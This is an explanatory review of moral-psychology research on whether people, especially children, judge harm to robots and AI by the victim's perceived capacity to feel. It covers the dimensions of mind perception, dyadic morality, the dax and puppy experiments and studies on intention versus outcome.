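# Do people judge harm to robots and AI by whether the victim can feel? Evidence from children and adults

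## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Moral psychology is the empirical study of how people decide that something is right or wrong. Some psychologists ask children and adults what they think of someone who knocks over a robot, yells at a voice assistant or torments a chatbot, and then try to work out what the answers depend on. Hitting a person is wrong at least partly because it hurts, so people might judge a blow to a robot by whether they think the robot felt it. They might also judge it by something else, such as who owns the robot or what hitting it suggests about the person's character.

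Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, used a story simple enough to serve as a standard case. A boy named Matt pushes Drew onto the ground. Drew is either another boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear, and the rest of the story stays the same. When Drew is a robot, it is easy to run together four questions about the push:

- Did the push hurt Drew? This concerns the outcome, meaning what an act does to its victim. Reinecke and colleagues asked it almost in those words, and participants who said yes then chose between "a teeny bit", "a little bit" and "a lot".
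- Was the push wrong? In a later experiment the researchers asked whether it was okay or not okay for Matt to push Drew. The answer to a question like this is an acceptability judgment.
- Is Matt to blame? Here they asked whether Matt should get in trouble, and how much. The answer is a punishment judgment.
- Does Drew matter for Drew's own sake? If so, Drew has moral standing, and a person who mistreats Drew wrongs Drew and not only Drew's owner.

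The answers to these questions can differ. In accidental harm, such as when Matt tries to help a boy up and drops him, the boy gets hurt but few people would want to punish Matt. In attempted harm, such as when Matt swings at the boy and misses, nobody gets hurt but Matt may still deserve to get in trouble. If Matt wrecks a neighbour's lawnmower, he has wronged the neighbour rather than the lawnmower.

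Reinecke and colleagues replaced the question about hurt with one about whether the push was "okay" because a person can accept that something suffers without caring morally that it does. They meant the new question to measure intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake, but a child could call the push "not okay" simply because robots are expensive. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell how the children had understood the question, because the children did not explain their answers in their own words.

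This evidence doesn't show whether a robot can feel. The entry on morality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a normative sense (what actually is good or bad) from a descriptive sense (what people consider good or bad). Experiments on robots and chatbots concern morality in the descriptive sense, and Reinecke and colleagues explicitly set aside whether any AI has moral standing. They mention Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient (capable of good and bad experiences) and that Google was therefore depriving it of its rights. The link between his belief about LaMDA's mind and his moral judgment is just as interesting to a psychologist if he was wrong about LaMDA.

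### Two dimensions of mind

Psychologists use the term mind perception for attributing mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. Researchers had generally assumed that mind perception varied along one dimension, from no mind to a lot of mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested this assumption with online surveys about 13 characters: seven living humans, ranging from a seven-week-old fetus to an adult man and including the respondent; a frog, a dog and a chimpanzee; a dead woman; God; and a robot called Kismet. Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain. Respondents compared the characters two at a time, 78 pairs in all, and marked on a five-point scale which of the two had more of that capacity. Another six surveys covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.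 In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

The researchers then averaged the ratings for each of the thirteen characters and looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to the next. Two scales accounted for 97% of the variation. The researchers named one experience, the capacity to feel, which was most closely related to hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. They named the other agency, the capacity to plan, remember, control oneself and act, which was most closely related to self-control, telling right from wrong and memory. Some capacities were related to both scales. According to the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, consciousness had a loading (roughly, a correlation) of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, whereas hunger had loadings of 0.97 and 0.15. Hunger and fear are therefore better test questions than consciousness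 for measuring experience alone, and Reinecke and colleagues asked about both.

Experience and agency were linked to different moral judgments. In one survey, respondents chose which of two characters it would be more painful to harm if they had to harm one. Their answers correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. In another, respondents chose which character would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death, and their answers correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Gray and colleagues connected this with an old philosophical distinction between moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong, and moral agents, who can do right or wrong. In the story of the push, Drew is the possible patient and Matt is the agent. How bad the push seems should therefore depend on Drew's capacity to feel, while how much trouble Matt gets into should depend on his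 capacity to plan and control himself.

These correlations are large, but they come from thirteen characters, only one of them a machine. The harm question also measures reluctance, since it asks how painful the respondent would find it to harm the character, and a person can find an act painful without thinking it wrong. Respondents valued more than experience, since both dimensions correlated with liking a character and wanting to save it from destruction.

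The survey described Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picked up social signals from sight and sound and responded with its gaze, face, posture and babbling. Respondents still gave it some agency but little experience, according to a summary by Reinecke and colleagues. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) got similarly low ratings of experience for a robot called Kaspar. They showed people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a twelve-second video of Kaspar and asked whether it could feel pain and fear, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.30 when the video showed only Kaspar's wiring from behind and 1.71 when it showed the humanlike face.

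In a second experiment, Gray and Wegner described a supercomputer to participants. People who read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions rated their unease at 3.27 out of 5, compared with 1.36 for a computer that could plan and control itself and 1.22 for one that was merely powerful. Gray and Wegner took this to mean that people regard experience as something machines fundamentally lack, and find it unnerving when a machine seems to have it. The 2007 and 2012 findings came a decade or more before chatbots that talk about their feelings became common, but Gray and Wegner did guess, in passing, that a chatbot good at conveying emotion might also be unnerving.

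### A wrong as a pair of minds

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, developed the link between mind and morality into a general theory called dyadic morality. It holds that people recognise a wrong by matching it to a mental template of a dyad, or pair, made up of an intentional agent and a suffering patient. This is similar to how they recognise a dog by its fur, tail and bark, even though some dogs lack one of these. The two minds only have to be perceived, so a robot can fill the role of patient for an onlooker who is sure it suffers, whether or not it does.

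The later version of the theory keeps the template but makes harm a matter of degree. People condemn an act more when the agent seems more capable of planning, the patient seems more capable of feeling, and the agent more clearly damages the patient. An executive who slaps a two-year-old scores high on all three. A toddler who squashes an ant scores low, because toddlers plan little and most people think ants feel little. Breaking a norm and arousing bad feeling also contribute, but perceived harm makes an act immoral rather than merely odd or unpleasant. In the case of Matt and the robot, the agent and the shove are obvious, but it is doubtful whether the robot counts as a patient.

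On this view, people who disagree about an act often disagree about whether it has a victim. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, argue that people everywhere base their perceptions of harm on intention, causation and suffering, but that culture affects where they see these elements. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, report twelve studies in which people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable predicted their moral judgments. Robots would be another case in which people disagree about who can suffer.

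The main objection to the dyadic theory comes from wrongs that seem to have no victim. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, tells of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story call the act wrong, and still do after looking for harm in it and finding none. Defenders of the theory reply that the researcher assumes the act is harmless but readers do not. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* re-examines this question, and other experiments suggest that people condemn such acts for the harm they could easily have caused. The dispute is still open. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) tests whether intent matters as much for impure acts as for harmful ones, and its results are consistent with either several moral systems or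 a single system that works somewhat differently from one domain to another.

The objection also applies to pushing a robot over, though that act is very different from incest. If people can condemn an act while agreeing that nobody suffered, then a child may call the push wrong without believing that the robot can feel.

### The experience account and its rivals

Applied to machines, the dyadic theory implies that people judge harm to a machine by how much experience they attribute to it. The more they think Drew can feel, the worse they will judge Matt's push to be, and if they think Drew feels nothing, they will not think Matt has wronged Drew. The account would gain some support if people who attribute more experience to a robot also judge the push more harshly. It would gain much stronger support if an experimenter changed only what people believed about the robot's feelings and their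 moral judgments changed as a result. Stories in which hitting pleases and stroking hurts also test whether people judge an act by the victim's feelings or by how the act looks.

A rival hypothesis is that other features of the victim count as much as experience. Reinecke and colleagues mention two such features, being human and seeming dangerous, and agency is another. It would support this hypothesis if people attributed equal experience to two victims but judged their mistreatment differently.

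Moral concern may also come first and lead people to attribute a mind. A person who recoils at the push may then credit the robot with the kind of mind that would justify recoiling. A correlation between attributed experience and condemnation cannot rule this out. Haidt raised the same objection to a 1991 study by Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb, who found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and inferred that the belief shaped the judgment. Haidt pointed out that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well have produced the belief. If people attributed more mind to a robot after seeing someone harm it, without learning anything new about what it can do, that would suggest that concern can come first for machines too. The dyadic theory allows for this, which its proponents call dyadic completion, so someone could accept the theory and still doubt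 that judgments about robots start from beliefs about their feelings.

Alternatively, the push may be wrong because it damages something useful or because of what it reveals about Matt's character. In that case, we would expect people to condemn it equally however much experience they attribute to the robot, and to explain their judgment in terms of cost, ownership or Matt. In a 2023 Duke University study, children credited the voice assistant Alexa with more humanlike thoughts and emotions than a Roomba vacuum cleaner, but thought that neither deserved harm, as Neuroscience News reported. This supports the explanation only slightly, because a child might think that even a vacuum cleaner has enough feelings to deserve kindness.

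### Why researchers ask children

Suppose a five-year-old says that someone should not have pushed a robot, and a thirty-year-old doesn't mind. They may both believe it is wrong to hurt things that can feel, and disagree only about whether robots can feel. Or they may agree about what the robot feels, but the adult gives those feelings less weight. Either difference would produce the same verdicts, so we cannot tell from the verdicts alone which of the two changes as people grow up.

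A researcher can distinguish a change in beliefs about machines from a change in the rule for judging harm by asking the same participants, across a range of ages, what the robot can feel and whether pushing it was okay. If older children attribute less experience to the robot, but participants who attribute the same amount of experience give the same verdict whatever their age, then beliefs have changed and the rule has not. If participants who attribute the same amount of experience give different verdicts at different ages, the rule has changed. Both changes could happen at once.

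*Becoming speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar question about animals. Children favour humans over animals less than adults do, which might be because they care less about species itself or because they care less about differences in cognitive capacity. In the study, children and adults in the United States and Spain faced dilemmas in which they chose between individuals, with species (human or monkey) and level of cognitive capacity varied separately. Children were less likely than adults to put humans first, whatever the individuals' capacities, which looks like a change in the rule. But participants also tended to favour the individual with higher capacities, whatever its species, and this tendency was less robust in children. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the weight people give to cognitive capacity also changes with age.

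There is more reason to expect beliefs about robots to change with age. Several studies from before 2025 found that young children attribute mental abilities to machines more readily than older children and adults do. In a 2012 study described by Reinecke and colleagues, children and teenagers watched an experimenter mistreat a robot, and the 15-year-olds were less likely than the 9- and 12-year-olds to regard it as having a mind and moral standing. Such differences help researchers test whether moral judgments vary with beliefs about a robot's capacity to feel. This is hard to test among adults alone if nearly all of them rate that capacity close to zero, as they did in the Kaspar experiment.

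## Experiments in which hitting pleases and stroking hurts

Hitting almost always hurts, so a child who calls it wrong may be objecting to the harm or just to breaking a rule set by parents and teachers. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children judge hitting wrong by their third birthday and explain that it causes harm. At 3 and 4 they typically say that it would be wrong even if adults allowed it. But the theorists of moral development Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg both proposed that young children judge mainly by rules, according to the review *A social cognitive developmental perspective on moral judgment* (Heiphetz and Young, 2014). Children's explanations don't show whether they are judging by harm or by rules, because a child who has often heard "don't hit, it hurts" can repeat the reason without relying on it.

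Hitting usually hurts and stroking usually pleases, so it is hard to tell in a playground whether children are judging the act or its effect. Researchers can easily separate the two by telling children a story in which hitting pleases and stroking hurts.

### The dax

In *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment*, Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996) told 72 children aged 3, 4 and 5, and 24 undergraduates, about a girl whose parents brought her a dax, an invented animal. Inventing the animal let the researchers decide what it enjoyed. Some participants heard the story under normal conditions, in which the dax smiled when stroked and cried when hit, while others heard it under noncanonical conditions, in which hitting gave it pleasure and stroking hurt it.

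*The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording on children's and adults' moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, 2016) reports a partial repeat of the study in Britain and prints the original interview for one of the normal stories. The experimenter began by saying that a dax is "pretty normal" and has skin like ours, and explained how it reacts to stroking and hitting. The child then had to say how a dax reacts to each. Next the experimenter said that a girl called Anne was mean and wanted to hurt the dax. The child answered the questions about the dax's reactions again, heard that Anne knew about them too, and predicted what she would do. The experimenter then said that the dax wiggled away and Anne stroked it by mistake. Finally, the child said whether it was okay for Anne to stroke the dax, how good or bad it was, and whether she should get in trouble.

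In other versions of the story, the girl was kind, or she managed to do what she wanted. Suppose she wants to make the dax happy and succeeds. Under normal conditions, she strokes it and it smiles. Children will say this is okay whether they judge by the act, because stroking is gentle, or by the outcome, because the dax liked it. Under noncanonical conditions, she hits the dax to make it happy, and it smiles. Children who judge by the act will now say this is not okay, because she hit an animal, while those who judge by the outcome will still say it is okay.

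The table shows how each child would answer in all four combinations of act and effect.

| Condition | What the girl does | How the dax reacts | A child who judges by the act | A child who judges by the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Strokes it | Smiles | Okay | Okay |
| Normal | Hits it | Cries | Not okay | Not okay |
| Noncanonical | Strokes it | Cries | Okay | Not okay |
| Noncanonical | Hits it | Smiles | Not okay | Okay |

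Most participants at every age judged acceptability by the outcome alone. Nobes and colleagues report that 80.7% of the children and 75% of the undergraduates did so in the normal condition. Every blow hurts and every stroke pleases in that condition, so those figures show only that most participants were not going by what the girl intended, and not that the outcome matters more than the act. The proportions were similar in the noncanonical condition, where hitting pleases and stroking hurts, so most participants accepted hitting when the dax enjoyed it and objected to stroking when it hurt.

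This result is convincing partly because the experimenter asked whether it was okay "to hit the dax", which gave a child with a firm rule against hitting every opportunity to apply it. But the procedure may also have led children to give more weight to the outcome. They had to say twice how the dax reacts to each act, and its smile or tears were the last thing they heard about before the moral question. Earlier studies cited by Nobes and colleagues found that children give more weight to an outcome when they have just heard about it. Nobes and colleagues also showed that children take the girl's intention into account when they are asked about her instead of about hitting or stroking. But their replication used only stories in which hitting and stroking have their normal effects, so it did not test whether children would again accept hitting a dax that likes it.

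It is also possible that the children did not think of the reversed act as hitting in the usual sense. If a dog wags its tail when its owner thumps its side, most people would call the thump a pat. A child may have thought of the happy dax in the same way, and so still accepted the rule against hitting but decided that it didn't apply. Even then, the child's verdict would have depended on the animal's reaction, since nothing else distinguished the pat from the blow.

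### Predicting what the girl will do

The 3-year-olds did poorly at one part of the task, predicting what the girl would do when the effects were reversed. If she wants to hurt a dax that cries when stroked and smiles when hit, the right prediction is that she will stroke it. A child who predicts that she will hit it has made a mistake, but not a moral one.

To make the prediction, the child has to start from the girl's wish, recall a dax's unusual reactions, and work out which act would fulfil the wish. The child also has to resist the ordinary assumption that people who want to hurt animals hit them. None of this requires an opinion about whether hurting the dax is wrong, so a right or wrong prediction doesn't show whether the child objects to cruelty.

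By the time of the moral question, the child already knew what the girl had done and whether the dax had smiled or cried, and could judge the act from that reaction without working out anybody's plan. A child who failed to judge by outcome would condemn the blow despite seeing that the dax was happy, or approve of the stroke despite seeing it cry.

The 3-year-olds whose answers were counted could say what a dax does when someone hits it, but they often could not use that knowledge to predict another person's behaviour. According to Nobes and colleagues, the original researchers left out the later answers of children who got the repeated questions about the dax's likes and dislikes wrong, so the poor predictions are not evidence that the 3-year-olds had forgotten how it reacts. Prediction is much easier when acts have their usual effects. In the British replication, 4- and 5-year-olds gave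 wrong predictions only about 10% of the time, though they were also older than the children who had struggled.

In any experiment with an unfamiliar victim, a young child who makes odd predictions about the victim may still judge harm to it by the same standard as an adult.

### Fear, embarrassment and unusual reactions

A blow hurts nearly everyone, and a child can learn that without paying attention to any particular victim. But what scares one person delights another. In *Children's judgments of psychological harm in normal and noncanonical situations*, Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson (2001) therefore repeated the experiment with fear and embarrassment instead of pain, testing 92 participants who were 3-, 5- and 7-year-olds and adults.

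In one normal story, a boy called Chris loves puppies and is terrified of tarantulas. His friend Ethan wants to give him a puppy for his birthday, but someone at the pet store puts a tarantula in the box by mistake. The researchers specified that the tarantula was not poisonous and didn't bite, so it could harm Chris only by frightening him. In a noncanonical version, a puppy frightens the boy who receives it. Another set of stories used clothing to test embarrassment and pride.

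Participants of all ages judged it wrong to frighten or embarrass someone who was unwilling, even when that person's reaction was unusual. In the animal story under normal conditions, 68.7% of the children and 92% of the adults judged acceptability by the outcome alone. Nobes and colleagues again describe the noncanonical figures as similar.

The puppy is in some ways a better test than the dax. Children are taught not to hit, and the researchers had to overcome that rule with a story about an animal that enjoys being hit. No rule forbids giving someone a puppy, so a child who says it is not okay to give this boy one must have considered how he in particular would feel. Helwig and colleagues concluded that children as young as 3 can consider another person's unusual perspective when making a moral judgment.

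Young children can apparently judge harm by the victim's feelings well before they do so reliably, and they may do so less readily when something else competes for their attention. Hildebrandt, Helwig and Turiel (1995), in *Children's Judgments about Psychological Harm in Social Context*, told 72 children aged 6 to 11 about name-calling during a game, and varied the intentions, the consequences and the context of the game. Younger children were more likely than older ones to ignore intentions and consequences, or the recipient's perspective, and to concentrate on features such as the rules of the game. Differences between the stories may explain why Helwig and colleagues found that even 3-year-olds could consider the recipient's perspective. Their birthday story mentioned the boy's fear several times and contained no rule that might make the gift acceptable, while the name-calling took place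 in a game whose rules might seem to excuse it.

Heck, Bregant and Kinzler (2021), in *There Are No Band-Aids for Emotions*, asked 456 children aged 5 to 10 to compare emotional harms with physical ones. Older children judged emotional harm to be more severe, relative to physical harm, than younger children did, mainly because they thought emotional harm hurt more. Children's ideas about how much physical harm hurts changed little with age. Older children were also more likely to expect that the victim would remember an emotional harm and that it would happen again.

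This is consistent with the earlier finding that even 3-year-olds think it wrong to frighten someone, since a child can call an act wrong and still consider it minor. Children may judge acts by how much they hurt at every age, and judge insults more severely once they come to believe that insults hurt more. But the direction of influence is uncertain, because adults may instead teach children that insults are serious, and the children may conclude that insults must hurt a great deal.

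The results also suggest that participants considered more than hurt. In the second experiment, Heck and colleagues included accidental harms and harms that someone intended but did not complete. The relative severity of emotional harm rose with age only when the perpetrator both intended the harm and caused it.

### When crying does not make an act wrong

So far the evidence is consistent with the simple rule that an act is wrong if the victim ends up feeling bad. But crying upsets people, and children may call an act bad merely because it leads to crying, which hardly counts as a moral judgment. Heiphetz and Young describe the psychologist James Blair's proposal that healthy people have a mechanism that inhibits violence when they notice cues such as tears. If children's verdicts are only a by-product of a reaction like this, which the crying dax triggered and the smiling dax didn't, the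 experiment reveals little about what children think makes an act wrong.

Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006), in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, designed a story to test what they called the "knee jerk" hypothesis, that children simply react to distress. In the story, James and Tammy each have a cookie, and James wants to eat both. The teacher says that anybody can eat their own cookie. Tammy eats hers, and James becomes very unhappy and starts to cry. If the hypothesis is right, children should say that Tammy did something bad.

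The researchers compared this with two other stories. In one, Catherine pulls Sally's hair and Sally cries. In the other, Johnny wears his pajamas to school, which breaks a convention but hurts nobody. After each of these two stories, the experimenter asked whether the act was okay, whether it was bad, and then whether it would be okay if the teacher allowed it. A second set of stories had the same structure. In its version of the cookie story, a girl has her turn on a swing and then cries because a boy takes his turn.

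The participants were 15 typically developing children aged 4 and 5 and 17 older children with autism. The researchers included the second group because they also wanted to know whether basic moral judgment depends on the ability to understand other people's beliefs. Each child in that group had failed at least one of two standard tests of this ability.

Both groups judged eating one's own cookie much more favourably than pulling someone's hair, although each act left a child in tears. The teacher's permission does not explain the difference. When the children imagined that the teacher allowed hair-pulling, they still judged it negatively, averaging −0.41 in both groups on a scale from −1 (not okay) to +1 (okay). The average for wearing pajamas with permission was 0. Even among acts the teacher had allowed, the children judged Tammy significantly more favourably than Catherine.

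The samples were small, there were only two stories of each type, and only seven of the children with autism heard the second set. But the difference between the hair-pulling and the cookie was large, and a study of behaviour provides similar evidence. In a 2013 experiment by Hepach and colleagues, described by Heiphetz and Young, 3-year-olds played a drawing game with two adults. One adult cut a blank sheet of paper, cut a small piece from the other adult's paper without spoiling the drawing on it, or cut across the drawing. The other adult then acted upset. Children checked on this adult and helped with a later task when the drawing had been ruined, but they were significantly less sympathetic when the damage was trivial. When they did not know why the adult was upset, they showed about as much concern as when the drawing had been ruined.

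Sympathy is not the same as moral judgment, but the last finding helps interpret the dax study. Children seem to assume that distress is justified unless they have a reason to think otherwise. They had such a reason with James, who had no claim to Tammy's cookie, but not with the dax, which cried when the girl did something that hurt it.

The children took the boy's terror of the puppy into account but dismissed James's tears, even though being terrified of a puppy is more unusual than wanting a second cookie. Oddness therefore can't be what disqualifies a reaction. Leslie and colleagues suggest that children tacitly judge whether the act was fair or justified, or whether the distress was reasonable. Either idea would explain the cookie case. Fairness seems to deserve more attention in the puppy case, because it can be unkind to hand someone the thing he fears even if the fear is unreasonable.

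The cookie story rules out the simple rule that an act is wrong whenever it makes someone feel bad. It is much weaker evidence against the dyadic theory, which requires an agent who harms a patient as well as a patient who suffers. Tammy doesn't do anything to James; she eats her own food near him, and he is unhappy about it. The theory still has to explain how children decide that one person's act has harmed another, and ideas about ownership seem to be part of the answer.

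### Victims who do not complain

An act might be wrong even if the victim shows no distress. In *When Victims Don't Cry*, Shaw and Wainryb (2006) interviewed 120 participants, 24 at each of the ages 5, 7, 10, 13 and 16, about stories in which one child unfairly demands something from another, such as some markers or a seat in the cafeteria. The victim refuses, gives in, or pretends to give in while secretly resisting.

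Between 88% and 100% of participants condemned the child who made the demand, whatever the victim did. Most of the older participants could have been judging by the victim's feelings, because they thought that even a victim who gave in felt bad. The 7- and 10-year-olds mostly thought that this victim felt sad, and the 16-year-olds most often thought that the victim felt afraid.

The 5-year-olds are harder to explain in this way. About half of the emotions they attributed to a compliant victim were sadness, but 46% were good feelings about having been kind or helpful. Nearly all the 5-year-olds condemned the demand anyway, so some must have thought both that the victim felt good and that the other child had behaved badly. When they explained their verdicts on the demand in this version, they mentioned unfairness in 38% of cases and harm to the victim in 50%, so even at this age many were thinking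 about something other than hurt. Some may also have thought that the victim was unhappy about the demand at first but later pleased to have shared.

Heiphetz and Young review a similar finding in younger children. Two-year-olds showed more concern for an adult when someone had taken or destroyed the adult's property, even though the adult displayed no emotion. They conclude that visible distress is not necessary for moral judgment. But people can hide their feelings, and a child can guess that someone minds losing a toy without seeing tears, so removing visible distress from an experiment may not remove the suffering that participants imagine.

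### "Did it hurt?" and "Can it be hurt?"

The dax, the boy with the puppy and James all have feelings, and the experimenters told participants what each of them felt. Only the effect of the act varied. Children never had to wonder whether a character could feel, which is in doubt with a robot.

A punch can fail to hurt for two very different reasons. A boy wearing thick padding isn't hurt, but he could have been, and he may still feel insulted. A punch doesn't hurt a shop mannequin either, because nothing can. The boy has moral standing whether or not the punch does any damage, while most people would say that the mannequin has none. The dax experiment shows how children judge an act when the victim escapes harm or even enjoys it. To apply the result to a mannequin or a robot, we would have to assume that children judge the act in the same way when the victim cannot be hurt.

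Weisberg and Leslie (2012), in *The Role of Victims' Emotions in Preschoolers' Moral Judgments*, tested something much closer to that assumption, and their results count against it. They asked 72 preschoolers to judge acts toward characters who could or could not feel hurt, and who did or did not cry. The children's judgments depended on the kind of act, not the kind of victim. In a second study, with 37 preschoolers, they varied whether the act was a moral violation, a breach of convention or neither, and whether the victim cried. Again, the type of act mattered most. Only a group of 12 children with autism also gave weight to the crying. This is a little surprising, because the children with autism in the earlier study did not judge Tammy more harshly when James cried.

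Zelazo and colleagues found that preschoolers judged hitting the dax by its outcome, which seems to be the opposite of what Weisberg and Leslie found, since the preschoolers they tested judged by the act. The results may differ because hitting pleased the dax under noncanonical conditions, whereas a character who cannot feel hurt gains nothing from a blow. A child who thinks that hitting needs a good excuse would find one only in the first case. If this is right, the dax experiment shows that children will set aside a rule against hitting when hitting pleases the victim, but leaves open whether they would do so when the victim feels nothing.

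A child who is told that a character can't feel hurt may not believe it, especially if the character then cries. So the children could have been judging by feelings they still attributed to the victim. Their verdicts alone would look the same as those of children who cared only about the act.

Comparing people with objects that plainly cannot feel gives a clearer contrast. In a 2006 study by Nichols and Mallon, also described by Heiphetz and Young, adults read versions of the trolley problem, a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five, with teacups in place of people. A mother tells her child not to break any cups, and a toy vehicle is about to run over several of them. The child saves them by throwing another cup at the vehicle, which breaks that cup. Most participants said that the child's action was acceptable, but most rejected the equivalent sacrifice of a person. Teacups are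 also cheap, easy to replace, and unlike people in nearly every other way, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether their inability to feel is what mattered.

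## How the same stories separate harm from intention

A girl who pulls another girl's hair usually means to hurt her and succeeds, so a child who condemns her could be objecting to the pain, to the wish to cause it, or to both. To tell these apart, researchers need stories of accidental or attempted harm, in which the intention and the outcome don't match. Piaget reported children's answers to such stories in 1932. According to *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013), he found that young children thought it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a very small one on purpose, and older children thought the opposite. Most children under about 10 said the well-meaning child was naughtier.

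Piaget thought that young children take their idea of wrongness from adults. Adults punish wrongs, and the most visible trigger for punishment is damage such as a stain or a broken cup, so young children conclude that bad results make an act wrong. Later, when they have to cooperate with other children their age, they start to care why people do things. Psychologists call this change the outcome-to-intent shift.

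If Piaget was right, young children judge a blow almost entirely by the harm they think it did to the victim. Their judgments would then be a useful guide to what they believe about the victim's feelings.

### Three rules for punishment

The experiments with the dax and the puppy included both kinds of mismatch between intention and outcome. In the story of attempted harm, Anne means to harm the dax but strokes it by mistake. In the matching story of accidental harm, Sally wants to stroke her dax, but it jumps up and she hits it. Children's judgments about punishment showed which of three rules each child was using.

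| Rule for punishment | Sally means to stroke the dax but hits it | Anne means to hit the dax but strokes it | A girl means to hit the dax and does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Trouble | No trouble | Trouble |
| Intention only | No trouble | Trouble | Trouble |
| Both required | No trouble | No trouble | Trouble |

According to *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment*, many 3-year-olds judged by outcome alone or intention alone, while older participants were more likely to require both. Nobes and colleagues report that of the 33 children who heard stories in which hitting hurts, eight judged by outcome alone, six by intention alone and nine by both, while the rest followed no consistent rule. On a scale from 0 (no trouble) to 2 (a lot of trouble), the children gave an average of about 0.58 to accidental harm, 0.28 to attempted harm and 1.30 to harm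 that the girl both intended and caused. The last figure is well above the sum of the other two, as we would expect if many children required both a bad intention and a bad outcome before giving much punishment.

Children judged by outcome more often in the later experiment, which was about fear. Of 33 children, 12 punished by outcome alone, one by intention alone and four by both. But the procedure probably exaggerated the difference, because the experimenter asked about punishment only when a child had called the act bad. In one story, the giver meant to bring a boy a tarantula but brought a puppy. A child who thought giving the puppy was fine was never asked whether the giver should get in trouble, and the researchers recorded this as no punishment.

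Even in these two studies, some children took intention into account when deciding on punishment. But when acts had their usual effects, no child or adult in either study judged acceptability by intention alone. The adults' ratings are especially odd. On a scale from 1 (really, really bad) to 5 (really, really good), they gave an average of 4.83 to a boy's failed attempt to terrify his friend in the puppy story. Nobes and colleagues argue that when adults give strange answers to a test for children, the test may not be measuring what the researchers intended.

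### Asking about the act and asking about the actor

Nobes and colleagues suspected that the wording of the question had produced this result. A person can think that Sally did nothing wrong and still answer "no" to "Is it okay for her to hit the dax?", because it is bad for the dax to be hit. The researchers told four of the original stories, all about accidental or attempted harm, to 138 British children aged 4 to 8 and 31 adults. Two stories were about a dax and two were about a puppy and a spider. Each participant answered the original question, which is about the act, for two of the stories. For the other two, they answered a question about the actor: "Is Anne good, bad or just okay?"

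When the researchers asked about the actor, they also left out the lines describing Anne as nasty and fond of hurting everyone, because those lines would have revealed the answer. The children heard less about her intentions as a result, which should have made them more likely to judge by outcome.

Participants judged by outcome far less often when asked about the actor than when asked about the act. An answer counts as outcome-based if it treats an accidental harm as bad or an attempted harm as good. Participants gave such answers 96.3% of the time to the question about the act and 25.7% of the time to the question about the actor. The table gives the percentages by age for both questions and for the punishment question, which the interviewers asked next and always worded the same way.

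| Age | Outcome-based answers about the act | Outcome-based answers about the actor | Outcome-based punishment, after the question about the act | Outcome-based punishment, after the question about the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 96.7% | 45.9% | 55.8% | 44.7% |
| 5–6 | 94.6% | 29.4% | 58.0% | 47.1% |
| 7–8 | 95.3% | 15.6% | 44.5% | 30.2% |
| Adults | 98.5% | 12.1% | 26.7% | 19.0% |

Answers about the act hardly change with age, so a researcher who asked only about the act would conclude that there is no shift from judging by outcome to judging by intention. Answers about the actor do change a great deal, from roughly equal weight on intention and outcome among the 4- and 5-year-olds to mostly intention in the older groups.

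Children who were more or less guessing could produce a split similar to the youngest group's 45.9%. The youngest children had followed the stories fairly well, since children of all ages got only 1.5% of the questions about basic facts wrong. But when the interviewers asked the youngest why the actor should or shouldn't get in trouble, 7.2% of their punishment judgments rested on a misunderstanding, and another 16.7% came with no explanation or an irrelevant one.

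A punishment judgment can also look outcome-based because the child is predicting what the parents will do rather than saying what they think is right. A child who says that Anne shouldn't get in trouble may be thinking that her parents saw only a girl stroking her pet. So whenever a participant gave an outcome-based punishment judgment, the interviewer asked whether the parents should tell the actor off if they found out what he or she had tried to do. The 4- and 5-year-olds switched to an intention-based answer in 75 of 104 cases (72.1%). The proportion was 80.0% at ages 5 to 6, 86.4% at ages 7 to 8 and 92.9% among adults.

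These switches show that the children could judge by intention, but not that they had done so from the start. As Nobes and colleagues point out, the question reminded the children of what Anne had tried to do, and a similar question that stressed the dax's smile might have led other children to switch the other way. A young child may also take a second question about punishment as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

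### What "not okay" might mean

This replication makes it hard to maintain that young children ignore intention. It affects the earlier finding that children accept hitting a dax that enjoys it less, because that finding concerned the difference between an act and its effect, whatever the girl meant to do. But it raises a doubt about that finding too. Children who said that hitting the dax was "not okay" may have been judging the girl's act morally, or only reporting that things had turned out badly for the dax. If they were only reporting, the experiment shows that they knew when the dax was hurt, but not that they thought the hurt made the act wrong.

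There is good reason to think they were only reporting the outcome. Adults gave outcome-based answers about the act 98.5% of the time, but their answers about punishment show that many of them do consider intentions morally relevant. In 71.8% of cases, adults followed an outcome-based answer about the act with an intention-based answer about punishment, for instance by saying that it was not okay to hit the dax but that Sally should not get in trouble. Participants' explanations also convinced Nobes and colleagues that many had taken the question about the act to be solely about the outcome. In their view, such an answer is not a moral judgment of the actor, because that would have to take the actor's intention into account. "Not okay" would then mean only that the outcome was bad.

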